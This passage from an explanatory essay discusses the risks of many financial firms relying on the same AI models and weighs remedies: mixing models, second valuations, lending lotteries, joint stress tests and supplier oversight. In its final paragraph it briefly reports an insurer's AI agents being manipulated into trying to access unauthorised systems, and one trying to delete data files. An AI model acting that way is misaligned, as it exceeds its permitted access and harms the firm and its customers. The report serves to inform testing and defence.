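Human choice is probably the strongest limit today, because banks still keep people involved in most core decisions, though it is uncertain how long they will. The Financial Stability Board warns that staff may trust automated output too readily. In Meng and Chen's model, unused skills may also decay, which would make it harder to return to human judgment later. People who can overrule a model may also do so badly, as rating agency staff did when they enlarged the AAA tranches of the riskiest CDOs.

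### When different models are worth their cost

The obvious remedy is for firms to use different models, but someone then has to use a less accurate one. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, works out when that is worthwhile. In the model, each farm follows one program's advice on nitrogen, phosphate and potash. Part of the program's error is specific to the farm, and the rest hits every farm that uses the program. If many farms choose among equally accurate programs with unrelated shared errors, the average loss is close to

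loss = (e/2) × (1 + w·s·C)

where e is the size of a program's error, s is the part of it that all its users share, and w is the weight given to the harm from farms' combined errors. C is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 if every farm uses one program and 1/3 if three programs split the market equally. With Belgaid's main assumptions, a w of 20 and an s of 0.25, moving from one program to three equal ones cuts the loss by 56%. If w is zero, it changes nothing.

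Real programs differ in accuracy. Belgaid used published test results for nine types of model on five Moroccan cereal crops. The study's thresholds imply that the second-best model's error was about 18% to 117% larger than the best model's, depending on the crop. With no harm to others, spreading farms equally across the top three models therefore increased the total loss. With a w of 20 and average error allowed to rise by at most 10%, a mixture of models reduced the loss by 10.89% to 41.53%, but the best model was still used for 57% to 92% of the farms.

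The gains shrink when the programs make similar mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the reduction was 1.19% to 15.94%, and at 0.95 or more it was negligible. Belgaid assumed these correlations, along with w and s, and judged accuracy against another system's recommendations rather than actual harvests, so the percentages do not measure benefits to farmers. The conditions are more useful because they apply to any decision in which one user's error can harm another.

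Zillow's losses from buying houses fell almost entirely on the company itself, so it would have had no reason to use a less accurate model for the sake of variety. Losses spread much more among banks that hold the same bonds with borrowed money, because one bank's forced sale lowers the value of every other bank's holdings. But a bank that accepts a less accurate model bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it is unlikely to volunteer.

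### Other remedies

A lender can reduce its own exposure by getting a second estimate from a different source. Suppose two valuations of a house each have a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, the average of the two has a typical error of 7.1%. If their correlation is 0.77, the figure Spiro found for three language models' forecasts, the average has a typical error of 9.4%. Replacing the second valuation with one from an independent appraiser whose typical error is 15% would lower that slightly, to 9.0%. A less accurate source can therefore be worth more than a second good model that makes the same mistakes, though it adds cost.

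Randomized decisions address a different harm, in which one score shuts the same person out everywhere. Suppose ten lenders use the same score and have a fixed amount to lend. An applicant just below the cutoff is rejected by all ten. If each lender instead ran its own lottery among borderline applicants, with a 50% chance of approval, the chance of being rejected by all ten would be about 0.1%. If applicants just above the cutoff default 5% of the time and those just below it 6%, the lottery raises the default rate on borderline loans only from 5% to 5.5%.

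The cost rises quickly if lenders extend the draw to applicants far below the line, because an unsuitable borrower who applied to all ten lenders would almost certainly get a loan from one of them. A draw also does not help a bond investor if the shared score underestimates everyone's risk, and it makes little sense when lenders have enough money for every sound borrower.

Joint stress tests can find losses that come from firms acting together. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell $2 billion of bonds in an emergency, and buyers can absorb $8 billion without a sharp fall in price. Each plan looks safe when a supervisor checks it alone, but together the funds need to sell $20 billion. The Bank of England has run a system-wide exercise that explored such forced selling, and says it may use future ones to study AI. These exercises take a lot of staff time, and their results depend on the scenario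 and the model, as S&P's low forecast of losses from falling house prices showed before the crash. If language models behave as unpredictably as they did in the European Central Bank's simulations, supervisors would also have to run each scenario many times.

Supervisors can also oversee suppliers directly. A 2023 British law lets regulators set requirements for outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England expects that some AI and data suppliers could eventually qualify. The law followed a 2021 recommendation from the Financial Policy Committee, which was concerned about firms' reliance on a few suppliers. A supplier's failure can interrupt banking and payment services, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024, but such an outage is obvious within minutes. If a model kept running while underestimating the same risk at every bank, the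 error might go unnoticed for years, so supervisors would need to compare the model's errors across customers as well as check that it stays online.

In its final guidance, published in October 2026, the Financial Stability Board asks financial firms to manage supplier concentration themselves. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 voluntary practices, including testing AI systems and planning for the loss of a supplier. Testing is worthwhile, since a life insurer in one of the board's case studies found that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one attempted to delete data files. But a firm can test only its own systems. To find out whether its competitors depend on the same model and make the same mistakes, it would need data that only the supplier or a regulator could collect.
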